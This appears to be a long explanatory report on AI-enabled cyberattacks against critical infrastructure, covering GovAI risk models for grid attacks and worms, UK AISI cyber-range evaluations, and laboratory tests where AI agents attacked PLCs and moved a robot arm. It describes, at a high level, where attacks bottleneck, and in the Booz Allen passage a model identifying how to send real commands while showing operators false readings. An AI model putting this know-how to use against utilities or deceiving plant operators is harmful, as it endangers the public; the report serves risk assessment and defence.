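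Fear of retaliation may also restrain attackers less at lower levels of damage. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an attacker wants to inflict billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. GovAI still considers the $100 billion case useful for understanding infrastructure risks more broadly, including smaller attacks.

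### Why a worm needs less coordination

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti, who also work at GovAI, modelled worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Their two main precedents are WannaCry, which they estimate did about $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. They found many published estimates for past worms unreliable.

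Both attacks could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, although it caused severe harm around the world. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could plausibly have done damage on the order of $100 billion.

They identify one main bottleneck, which they call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an elite one gives an attacker a high degree of control over a widely used program without the victim clicking on anything. By their definition, it must work against more than 10 million systems. The attacker has to do the hard work only once, because the worm reuses the exploit on every vulnerable machine it reaches. Nobody has to prepare each target or time the attacks to coincide.

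| | Attack on the US grid | Data-damaging worm |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest part | Coordinating varied skills across dozens to hundreds of targets | Developing one elite exploit |
| After the first success | Attackers prepare the next target | The worm copies itself |
| Precedent | Ukraine, 2015 | NotPetya, 2017 |
| Distance from precedent to the $100 billion case | About 12,000 times the disruption | About 10 times the damage |

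Some evidence for this bottleneck comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them, which suggests that the attackers had been missing such exploits. But Halstead and Righetti attribute recent major worms to states, which had plenty of other skills, so the leak is weaker evidence about what a lone hacker could do. Better evidence about lone hackers comes from 1998 to 2005, when security was weaker and individuals regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems.

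The ability to spread on its own does not make a worm good at sabotage. Stuxnet, a worm the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, physically damaged centrifuges. The malware alone cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, and a former head of the CIA put the whole operation, including spying and tests on mock centrifuges, at $1 billion to $2 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a data-damaging worm, which can ruin files on almost any computer in the same way, is several orders of magnitude cheaper to create.

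The drawback is that the attacker loses control, as NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine showed. That might deter a government that wants to hit one enemy and spare its own companies, but it would matter less to someone who only wants to cause damage. Halstead and Righetti expect many actors to try such attacks if AI makes them easier.

### From a list of requirements to a risk

Knowing what an attack requires is not enough to estimate how likely it is. A reader could accept all of GovAI's analysis of what a $100 billion attack on the grid would take and still put the chance of one this decade at one in ten or one in ten thousand. To quantify the risk from worms, Halstead and Righetti also had to estimate how capable and how willing different attackers are, and multiply those estimates by the likely damage.

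They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The respondents compared a scenario with no further progress in AI with one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled from the first scenario to the second. Under the risk model, expected damage from the first major attack would rise by $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

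These figures are rough. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the second included only four experts. The scenario assumes that anyone can download the AI models without safeguards, and the risk model does not account for defenders using the same AI to fix flaws first. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative and think it is hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model without safeguards would already reach that level.

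### Assumptions that decide the answer

An older scenario shows how much a result can depend on the modeller's starting point. In July 2015, five months before the Ukrainian attack, Lloyd's (2015), the London insurance market, published *Business Blackout* with the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC. Insurance Journal reported at the time that the estimated cost to the economy was $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015), described the attack as improbable but technically possible.

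In Lloyd's scenario, hackers take down 50 of about 700 generators, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *The Time Has Come to Gauge the Financial Risk*. GovAI considers coordination on that scale the binding constraint, whereas Lloyd's assumed it. That was reasonable for insurers, who wanted to know how large the claims could be (between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion), but it is a poor basis for deciding whether AI makes the attack more likely. Lloyd's basic version costs about $2,600 for each person without power, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario, so the same dollar threshold could correspond to a much smaller blackout under Lloyd's assumptions.

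The damage from a cyberattack also depends on its timing. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated New York's grid and found that a cyberattack or a heatwave alone caused negligible economic losses, but together they cost the state $2 million. Doubling the attacker's budget then raised unmet electricity demand ninefold and losses tenfold. These sums are tiny compared with $100 billion, but the increases show that a model that assumes an average day and a fixed budget can leave out most of the damage.

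Such assumptions can go unnoticed in official work. GAO once found that the US Department of Energy had assessed risks to the grid using a model that covered only part of the grid as it existed around 1980. *Securing the Grid*, by Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar, attributes much of the disagreement over which threats to the grid are most pressing to inconsistent modelling, and calls for common standards. Standards would make threat models easier to compare, but a mistake in a standard would affect every model that followed it.

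### Routes outside the model

GovAI's threat model covers cyberattacks, but AI can also help people plan physical attacks on the grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators tested four widely used AI platforms in the spring of 2026, and that two of them produced plans for such attacks. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were viable. They did not compare the platforms with an ordinary search engine, so the test does not measure uplift, and attacking a few substations is far from causing a week-long national blackout. The test does show that a low estimate for cyberattacks should not be read as a low estimate for all attacks on the grid.

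Accidents, such as the loss of control over agents that Nakasone worried about, could also cause serious damage, and the threat of retaliation does not prevent them. The former officials interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. An accident would be unlikely to hit hundreds of utilities at once, so this objection applies more to the $10 billion threshold than to the $100 billion one.

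Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that can rewrite their own code after release. Their estimates therefore do not cover the self-maintaining agent that Dubber and Lazar describe, which could change its methods when defenders fixed the flaw it was exploiting.

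## Attack tests in simulated company networks

Capture-the-flag tasks can't measure the ability to coordinate many skills, and GovAI identified that ability as the limit on a catastrophic grid attack. Evaluators have therefore turned to cyber ranges, where an agent has to carry an attack through a whole network. In April 2026, the best model completed a weakly defended range in 3 of 10 attempts. By 1 December, two newer models had completed a much better protected range in every run that finished.

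### Why puzzles were no longer enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in chat and then with capture-the-flag tasks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute also began to build its own networks because the public capture-the-flag puzzles it had adapted were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced models, and left out most of the monitoring that defenders do. Solvers also benefit from knowing that a puzzle contains a flaw, whereas most computers in a real company offer an intruder nothing useful.

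The puzzles had also become too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos scored 73% on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos was solving all six of the longest tasks in the institute's puzzle suite every time. Each of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. When a model scores close to 100%, the test can no longer measure how much better the next one is.

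Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to whether a model can complete a long attack, so evaluators have to measure the whole attack directly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, with no retries. It would complete the attack in about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). At 73% per step, it would succeed roughly once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos completed a 32-step range in 30% of its attempts, presumably because many steps were easier than an expert puzzle and it could retry failed steps.

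### Novices, chatbots and agents

The research institute RAND has shown how quickly puzzles can become obsolete. In an earlier experiment, it gave novices and more technical people up to eight hours to work on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with access to chatbots running the best models of August 2025. The chatbots provided no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks.

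In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running publicly available versions of Claude. It solved every task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

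No novices took part in this second test. Instead, the researchers tried to contribute as little as a novice would, which is a reasonable substitute if novices can install the agent and know what to ask for. The 2026 models were newer and also worked as agents, carrying out the steps themselves, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from no longer needing a person to follow the advice.

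In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier attack on the same target. This made the task easier than the researchers intended, but real attackers could have the same advantage, because organisations sometimes clean up only partially after a break-in.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will very soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already. They also think evaluators need to go beyond puzzles and passive networks and include active defenders. AI may also be helping defenders, and a test without them can't measure that. Tests with active defenders cost much more to build, and their results depend partly on how good the defenders are.

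### How a run works

To build a range, experts set up a network of virtual computers with the services a company would run, and usually include weaknesses that form a route from the starting point to a target. Evaluators give an agent a computer with ordinary security tools, a goal such as finding a protected piece of data, and a budget. The agent works without human help until it reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget.

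Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on its earlier ranges. A run of that length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Evaluators repeat runs because a model can do well on one attempt and badly on the next. One AISI exercise, which led to an incident in July 2026, involved 122 runs by seven models on two ranges.

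AISI reports both how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish, but an attacker may gain little from completing 22 steps out of 32. AISI also warns that a run may have stalled either because the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

### The Last Ones

The range that AISI used most in the first half of 2026, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with about 20 computers in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts inside the network without passwords and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

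Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first published result and 3 of 10 in its May report. By then a newer version of Mythos had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version kept the same name, so a safety test of a named model may be out of date once the developer releases another version.

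These counts are imprecise because each comes from only ten attempts. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, nine successes between them would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that the older one had failed to complete, which is further evidence that it is better.

The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

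Attackers may soon be able to download models with similar abilities. Anyone can remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and developers cannot withdraw the models after release. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable downloadable model it had tested, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. Each GLM-5.2 run cost about $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well, but cost only $1.19 per run. Neither downloadable model came close to finishing the range, and AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether such models will match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

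### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate work, management and research. It also has defences that many companies lack, such as a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines. Most importantly, the designers did not plant a route to the target, so an agent has to find weaknesses they did not know about, and may find none.

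AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. The goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research network. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved the range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

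Typical runs took longer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

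Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much stronger evidence than three in ten. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish, so it would overstate the model's success rate if any of those runs ended because the model was stuck.

The gap between these models was much smaller on individual tasks than on Zero Energy, where one succeeded every time and the other never did. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. A company that looked only at these scores could have concluded that the two models posed similar risks.

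Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network:

- An error in the router's settings gave the models an internal foothold that AISI had not intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
- The security software worked automatically, but there was no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.
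- One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The models ran without the safeguards that apply in their public versions.

The foothold matters most for interpreting the result, because Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, tests what a model can do once it can reach the inside of a network. Neither range shows that a model could have got in from the internet. How much the lack of safeguards matters depends on the attacker, since a criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past them, but someone who stole the model would not.

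In other respects, the range was harder to attack than many real networks because it had no real users who might make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which could make a network easier or harder to attack. Zorz notes that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance for the agent could each have improved the results. In Zero Energy, AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

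Irregular's conclusion about GPT-6 Astra appears to conflict with AISI's. Irregular found that the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The results may differ because the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened", or because AISI's runs often lasted more than a day. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where the new model scored 52% and the old one 51%. A model can thus become much better at breaking in without getting better at escaping notice. This matters when interpreting AISI's Zero Energy test, whose biggest omission was that nobody was watching for the model.

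### How Britain's cyber agency responded

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded on the same day. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised them to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency had helped to review Zero Energy's security design, so it was well placed to judge the significance of the result.

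Exposing fewer systems makes it harder to get in from outside, the part of an attack that the range did not properly test. It is sensible advice even for people who doubt that the result would carry over to their own networks. Updating within hours is practical for office computers but not for much industrial equipment, which needs the testing and planned outages that Stouffer and colleagues describe. An electricity company that followed the advice perfectly in its offices could still have old flaws in the control systems behind them.

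### A range with decoys and a simulated defender

AISI does not publish its ranges for others to run. In June, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) released *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, an open set of test environments built at Fudan University in Shanghai. One part contains 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, and tests whether an agent can get in from outside. The other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers, and tests how far an agent can spread after getting in. Only 43 of those computers are on a route through a network, and the rest are decoys. Some of the networks have antivirus software, and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

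The tests covered six combinations of model and agent software, with three runs of each. An agent could take up to 150 actions on a web application or 500 in a network, with a limit of two hours. A program checked each claimed success, so an agent could not earn credit merely by reporting one. For example, an agent had to leave a marker on a computer to show that it had gained access.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, averaging 16.1% on the web flaws and 31.7% on the network tasks. Its web score rose to 33.0% when the researchers told it which pages contained flaws and what type they were. Its network score rose to 46.3% when they gave it a map of the network and details of the weaknesses. It still failed more than half of the network tasks with these detailed hints, which suggests that finding the weaknesses was only part of the difficulty.

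The agents failed in fairly consistent ways. On web applications, they tended to stay on the obvious pages and miss routes deeper in the site. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. In the networks, agents wasted much of their effort on computers with no weakness. After taking over an internal wiki, they also did not search it systematically for the information that would have led them to the next system.

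Results also varied widely between runs. Over three attempts at the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws, but only 17 of them more than once. Counting every flaw it found at least once raises its score from 16.1% to 28.2%. Since attackers can keep trying, the higher figure may be closer to the real danger. For the same reason, a company that tests its own network with an agent should not feel reassured by a single failed run.

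The agents were also noisy. They repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and they left warnings in the logs. They could also adapt, for example by changing a malicious file after antivirus software deleted the first version. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking known malicious files is often not enough to stop an agent, but that the agents do not yet work quietly. An alert security team would have had many chances to notice them.

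| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Outside, but an error gave access to the inside | One known entry point |
| Route to the target | Planted | None planted | Planted, among 113 decoys |
| Security software | None | Automatic | In some networks |
| Active defenders | None | None | Simulated, in some networks |
| Best result | 6 of 10 runs | 12 of 12 runs | 31.7% of tasks |
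| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.5 |

The low scores in AgentCyberRange are compatible with the high ones in Zero Energy. AgentCyberRange tested older models and limited runs to two hours, while the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five. It also gave no credit for some real flaws that agents found, including previously unknown ones in popular software, because they were not on the researchers' list.

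The newer models may well have overcome some of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found, and their success on Zero Energy suggests that they are much better at sustained work. It doesn't show that they have become quieter, because noisy activity carried no penalty there. The most informative next test would put them in a network like AISI's where a competent team is trying to remove them.

### What this means for a utility's office network

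Attackers who want to reach pumps or turbines often begin in the operator's office network, where much of Assante and Lee's intrusion stage takes place. Office networks at a water company and a retailer look fairly similar, so the ranges are more relevant to this stage than to what happens in the plant. The ranges show that the best models, once inside such a network, can do much of the work of taking it over if nobody intervenes.

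Some operators are more likely than others to have somebody who would intervene. A large electricity company may have a security team on duty day and night, and alarms like those that agents set off in AgentCyberRange would give that team a chance to intervene. A small water company may have nobody watching at the weekend, so the absence of defenders in AISI's ranges is fairly realistic for it. Its network may also resemble The Last Ones more closely than it resembles Zero Energy.

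Even larger operators do not always fix weaknesses they know about. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of a critical infrastructure organisation's defences by specialists from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The organisation's security team had already identified a weakness, but its leaders gave it a low priority because they misjudged how likely attackers were to exploit it and how much harm would follow. CISA also found that staff needed continuous training and support to configure software securely and detect malicious activity. The test shows that a real network can contain weaknesses that Zero Energy's designers would have removed. However, it covered a single organisation and was carried out by people, so it can't show how common such failures are or how an AI agent would have performed.

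NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed the same kind of neglect, "tech on the cheap", for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses.

There is also some direct evidence that these skills carry over to real systems. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. One found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers understood the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This was a friendly test rather than an attack on a defended target. Still, AISI employs people who study this exact threat, and many utilities have no comparable staff.

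Such low costs weaken part of GovAI's argument about coordination. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, attempting to take over 100 office networks would cost about $17,000, and the runs could happen in parallel. Labour would no longer be the main obstacle to getting into many companies at once. The attackers would still need to find a way into each company, move from its offices to its control systems, and stay hidden in all of them until they were ready. The longest median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, and none of these ranges required an agent to stay hidden for weeks.

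## Attack tests on industrial control systems

An agent that has taken over a utility's office network still has to reach the control systems and use them to cause harm. In tests in 2026, none of them in a working plant, AI models completed an attack on a simulated industrial site, adapted an attack to a real programmable logic controller (PLC), and moved a robot arm in a laboratory used in place of a factory.

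### Why control of the network is not control of the plant

An intruder who reaches a control network can often send commands to the equipment. To cause a specific physical effect, the intruder also has to understand the process, cope with equipment that varies from plant to plant, get past independent safety systems, and outlast operators who can run the plant by hand.

Process knowledge means knowing what the machinery will do when a setting changes. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial attacks, and contrasts two attacks on targets in Israel. In the first, an intruder changed valve settings at a food producer and destroyed the compressors of its refrigeration system, which took engineers most of a week to rebuild. In the second, malicious software written for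 water treatment and desalination plants deleted itself because of a programming error. Help Net Security attributes the whole difference to process knowledge, which slightly overstates its role, because an AI model could probably have fixed the programming error. But the water software's industrial functions were also unfinished, and finishing them would have taken process knowledge.

The sabotage program fast16, whose core components date from 2005, is at the far end of the scale. It corrupted engineering simulations, including calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, so its makers must have understood weapon design, which very few attackers do.

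Variation between plants limits how far an attacker can reuse such knowledge. Even at the food producer, the replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers had to rework the whole system around them. An attack that works on one controller can also fail on a similar model from the same manufacturer.

Attackers can sometimes defeat the separate safety systems that Stouffer and colleagues describe. The security company Forescout worked out how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, but this took substantial expertise and effort.

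Operators can also limit the damage by switching to manual operation, as the Ukrainian power companies did in 2015. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a later attack blacked out Kyiv for several hours but did no lasting damage. Manual operation works less well when operators cannot trust their instruments or reach the equipment. The intruder at the Israeli food producer locked the staff out by changing the controller's credentials.

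AI could help with process knowledge in particular, because models are trained on a great deal of engineering text. So far, there is little evidence of this from real attacks. In the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, part of the Mexican breach, an AI model identified an industrial gateway that the attacker had not known about. Help Net Security takes this as a sign that the knowledge gap is closing. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes more cautiously that current models offer attackers no new industrial capabilities but make industrial systems more visible to them. Dragos' conclusion seems to fit this case better, because recognising a gateway on a network map is useful to an attacker but takes much less process knowledge than working out which valve to open.

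### How close each test comes to physical harm

Tests of AI on industrial systems fall into five levels, listed here from the furthest from physical harm to the closest:

| Level | What the model has to do | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Solve puzzles about industrial systems | Dragos contest, October 2025 |
| Planning | Write a complete attack plan that nobody carries out | Frenos study, October 2026 |
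| Simulated execution | Carry out an attack on a model of a site | Water plant model, summer 2025; Cooling Tower, May 2026 |
| Real devices | Attack physical controllers or machines in a laboratory | PLC test, September 2026; Booz Allen testbed, October 2026 |
| Working plant | Attack a site with its own operators, safety systems and product | None known |

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. A model might do badly at planning and still succeed in a laboratory, because a planner has to get everything right in advance, while an agent working on a real device can see the result of each attempt and correct its mistakes.

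### Puzzles and plans

The Dragos contest ran for 48 hours in October 2025, with more than 1,000 teams and 34 challenges. Most of the challenges involved analysing network traffic, suspicious programs and other traces of attacks on industrial systems. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* how their AI system, CAI, performed against the human teams. CAI was the fastest to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the quickest human team, and it led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours. Its makers stopped it after 24 hours, as planned. By then it had solved 32 challenges and had the same number of points as the eventual winner, but it finished sixth because other teams kept going.

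People helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers and giving minimal hints. They also used every official hint available, and the published comparison of scores leaves out the penalties for those hints. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore call the system automated but not fully autonomous.

The result shows that by late 2025 an AI system could analyse industrial evidence about as well as very good human teams, and faster at the start. But most of this work resembles investigating an attack afterwards. It required CAI to understand traces of industrial communications, not to predict how a boiler would respond to a command.

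The security company Frenos tested something closer to an attacker's work. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, its researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on 10 AI models, including 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps that would achieve a given objective. The success rates varied enormously:

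- Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts.
- Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%.
- The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2%.
- The best American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, which is too many for chance to explain the difference between 90% and 32%. One possible reason a downloadable model beat three supposedly stronger ones is that some models refused to plan attacks. A model that refused would score low however much it knew, and an attacker who removed its safeguards might get a much better plan from it. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check this or repeat the test.

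Frenos scored plans that nobody carried out. A plan that looks complete can still fail because a controller has an unusual setting or the operators notice. On the other hand, the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that better supporting software could have improved the results. Frenos also has a commercial interest. According to a company announcement carried by CIO Influence, it sells a platform for simulated attacks on industrial systems, and alarming results may help sell it. The 90% figure is best read as evidence that some models can identify a plausible route through an industrial network when given a description of it.

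### Cooling Tower and a model water plant

Cooling Tower is the AISI range that focuses on OT. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model had got stuck in the range's IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

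The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it could carry an attack all the way through. Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably it could do so, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It is also unclear what had improved since the older version. The tests never properly measured that version's industrial skills, so the newer one may have succeeded mainly because it was better at ordinary hacking.

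As in The Last Ones, the agent in Cooling Tower started inside an undefended network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. That matters more at an industrial site than in an office, because the operators are already watching the process. Cooling Tower is also a simulation, so its designers decided what counts as an effect on the plant. An attack that succeeds there might fail on real machinery that behaves differently from their model.

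Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an earlier project that used a more specialised simulation. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could find weaknesses and check whether their fixes worked. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

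That estimate is about speed. The researchers had written tools in advance for many of the actions, and they told Claude which attacks to imitate. When one of those tools failed, the model switched to another known method without being told to, a small sign of the adaptability that later models showed in AISI's ranges. Anthropic, which makes Claude, presents the project as a proof of concept for defenders. The same time saving would help an attacker who has a copy of the target on which to rehearse, as Assante and Lee describe.

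### A PLC and a robot arm

In early September 2026, Forescout published a test on a physical PLC. It had already written an attack that let it run its own code on one controller model from the German company WAGO. For the test, Forescout asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar WAGO model, and gave Claude the original attack, the second model's firmware and the device itself.

Claude succeeded, but only with extensive help. Several sessions failed or ran out of context, and the researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6. They also steered it away from dead ends and pointed it to the location of the flaw. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. After solving the main problem, Claude produced two working demonstrations in only 12 minutes. Each made the PLC send a harmless message.

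Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. If so, the uplift for an expert was zero or negative. The test doesn't show what a novice could have done, since the expert's help was essential. It also used a model much weaker than the best of late 2026. No public test has repeated the PLC experiment with a model that can solve Zero Energy.

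Adapting an attack to 100 models of controller would cost roughly $54,000, at about $536 each, which a government or a criminal group could easily afford. The expert's time would be a much bigger obstacle. If better AI models no longer need an expert's help, the variety of equipment will protect plants much less than it does now.

News coverage connected the test to drinking water. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described the targets as PLCs that water utilities and other industries use. The PLC in Forescout's laboratory was not running a pump or any other equipment. Forescout discusses water utilities as victims of other recent attacks on exposed controllers, in which the attackers did not need methods as sophisticated as those in the test. Attackers are also turning to AI for help with PLCs. US agencies warned in August about AI-generated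 scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026).

The test that came closest to a real plant took place at the contractor Booz Allen's laboratory in Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mock factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The operators told the models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

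In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took over the control room screens. It also identified the option of sending real commands while showing the operators false readings, which would undermine the manual operation that plants rely on. The defences had some effect, though the models often found another way. Security tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely.

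These results are much stronger evidence of autonomous industrial hacking than Forescout's, because the models solved most problems themselves. A person had to approve every physical action, but approving an action is different from working out how to perform it. The score of eight out of eight counts objectives met rather than successes over repeated attempts, and Booz Allen chose the objectives. The company also had a commercial interest in the results, because six weeks earlier it had announced a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026).

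Moving an arm shows that a model can control a machine, but it takes little understanding of what the factory makes. A harder test would require a model to ruin a batch of medicine without the operators noticing, or to damage a compressor while the safety system was working. According to Pogorelec, the models mostly did things a skilled engineer could do, and their main advantage was speed. In a single run, they did work that used to take several specialists days. That would ease the coordination problem in GovAI's scenario.

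### The missing test on a working plant

Some AI tests have involved equipment outside a laboratory. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that CAI examined heat pumps made by Ecoforest and gained the ability to change their heating settings remotely. They say it did this without human intervention, but they also label the exercise semi-autonomous. The weaknesses were still there more than 120 days after the researchers told the manufacturer. Heat pumps are real industrial products, but a fault in one is far less dangerous than a fault in a refinery, and the test did not involve a staffed plant.

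A test on a working plant would include the protections that laboratory tests mostly leave out, such as operators who know how the process normally behaves and can shut it down. However, plant owners have good reason to refuse such a test. It would be safer to put an AI attacker into an exercise with real operators. SANS, a security training organisation, describes Locked Shields, an international exercise that teaches teams to keep critical infrastructure running "through a successful attack". Nearly all the participants are military staff, so an exercise meant to measure a utility's resilience would need the utility's own operators.

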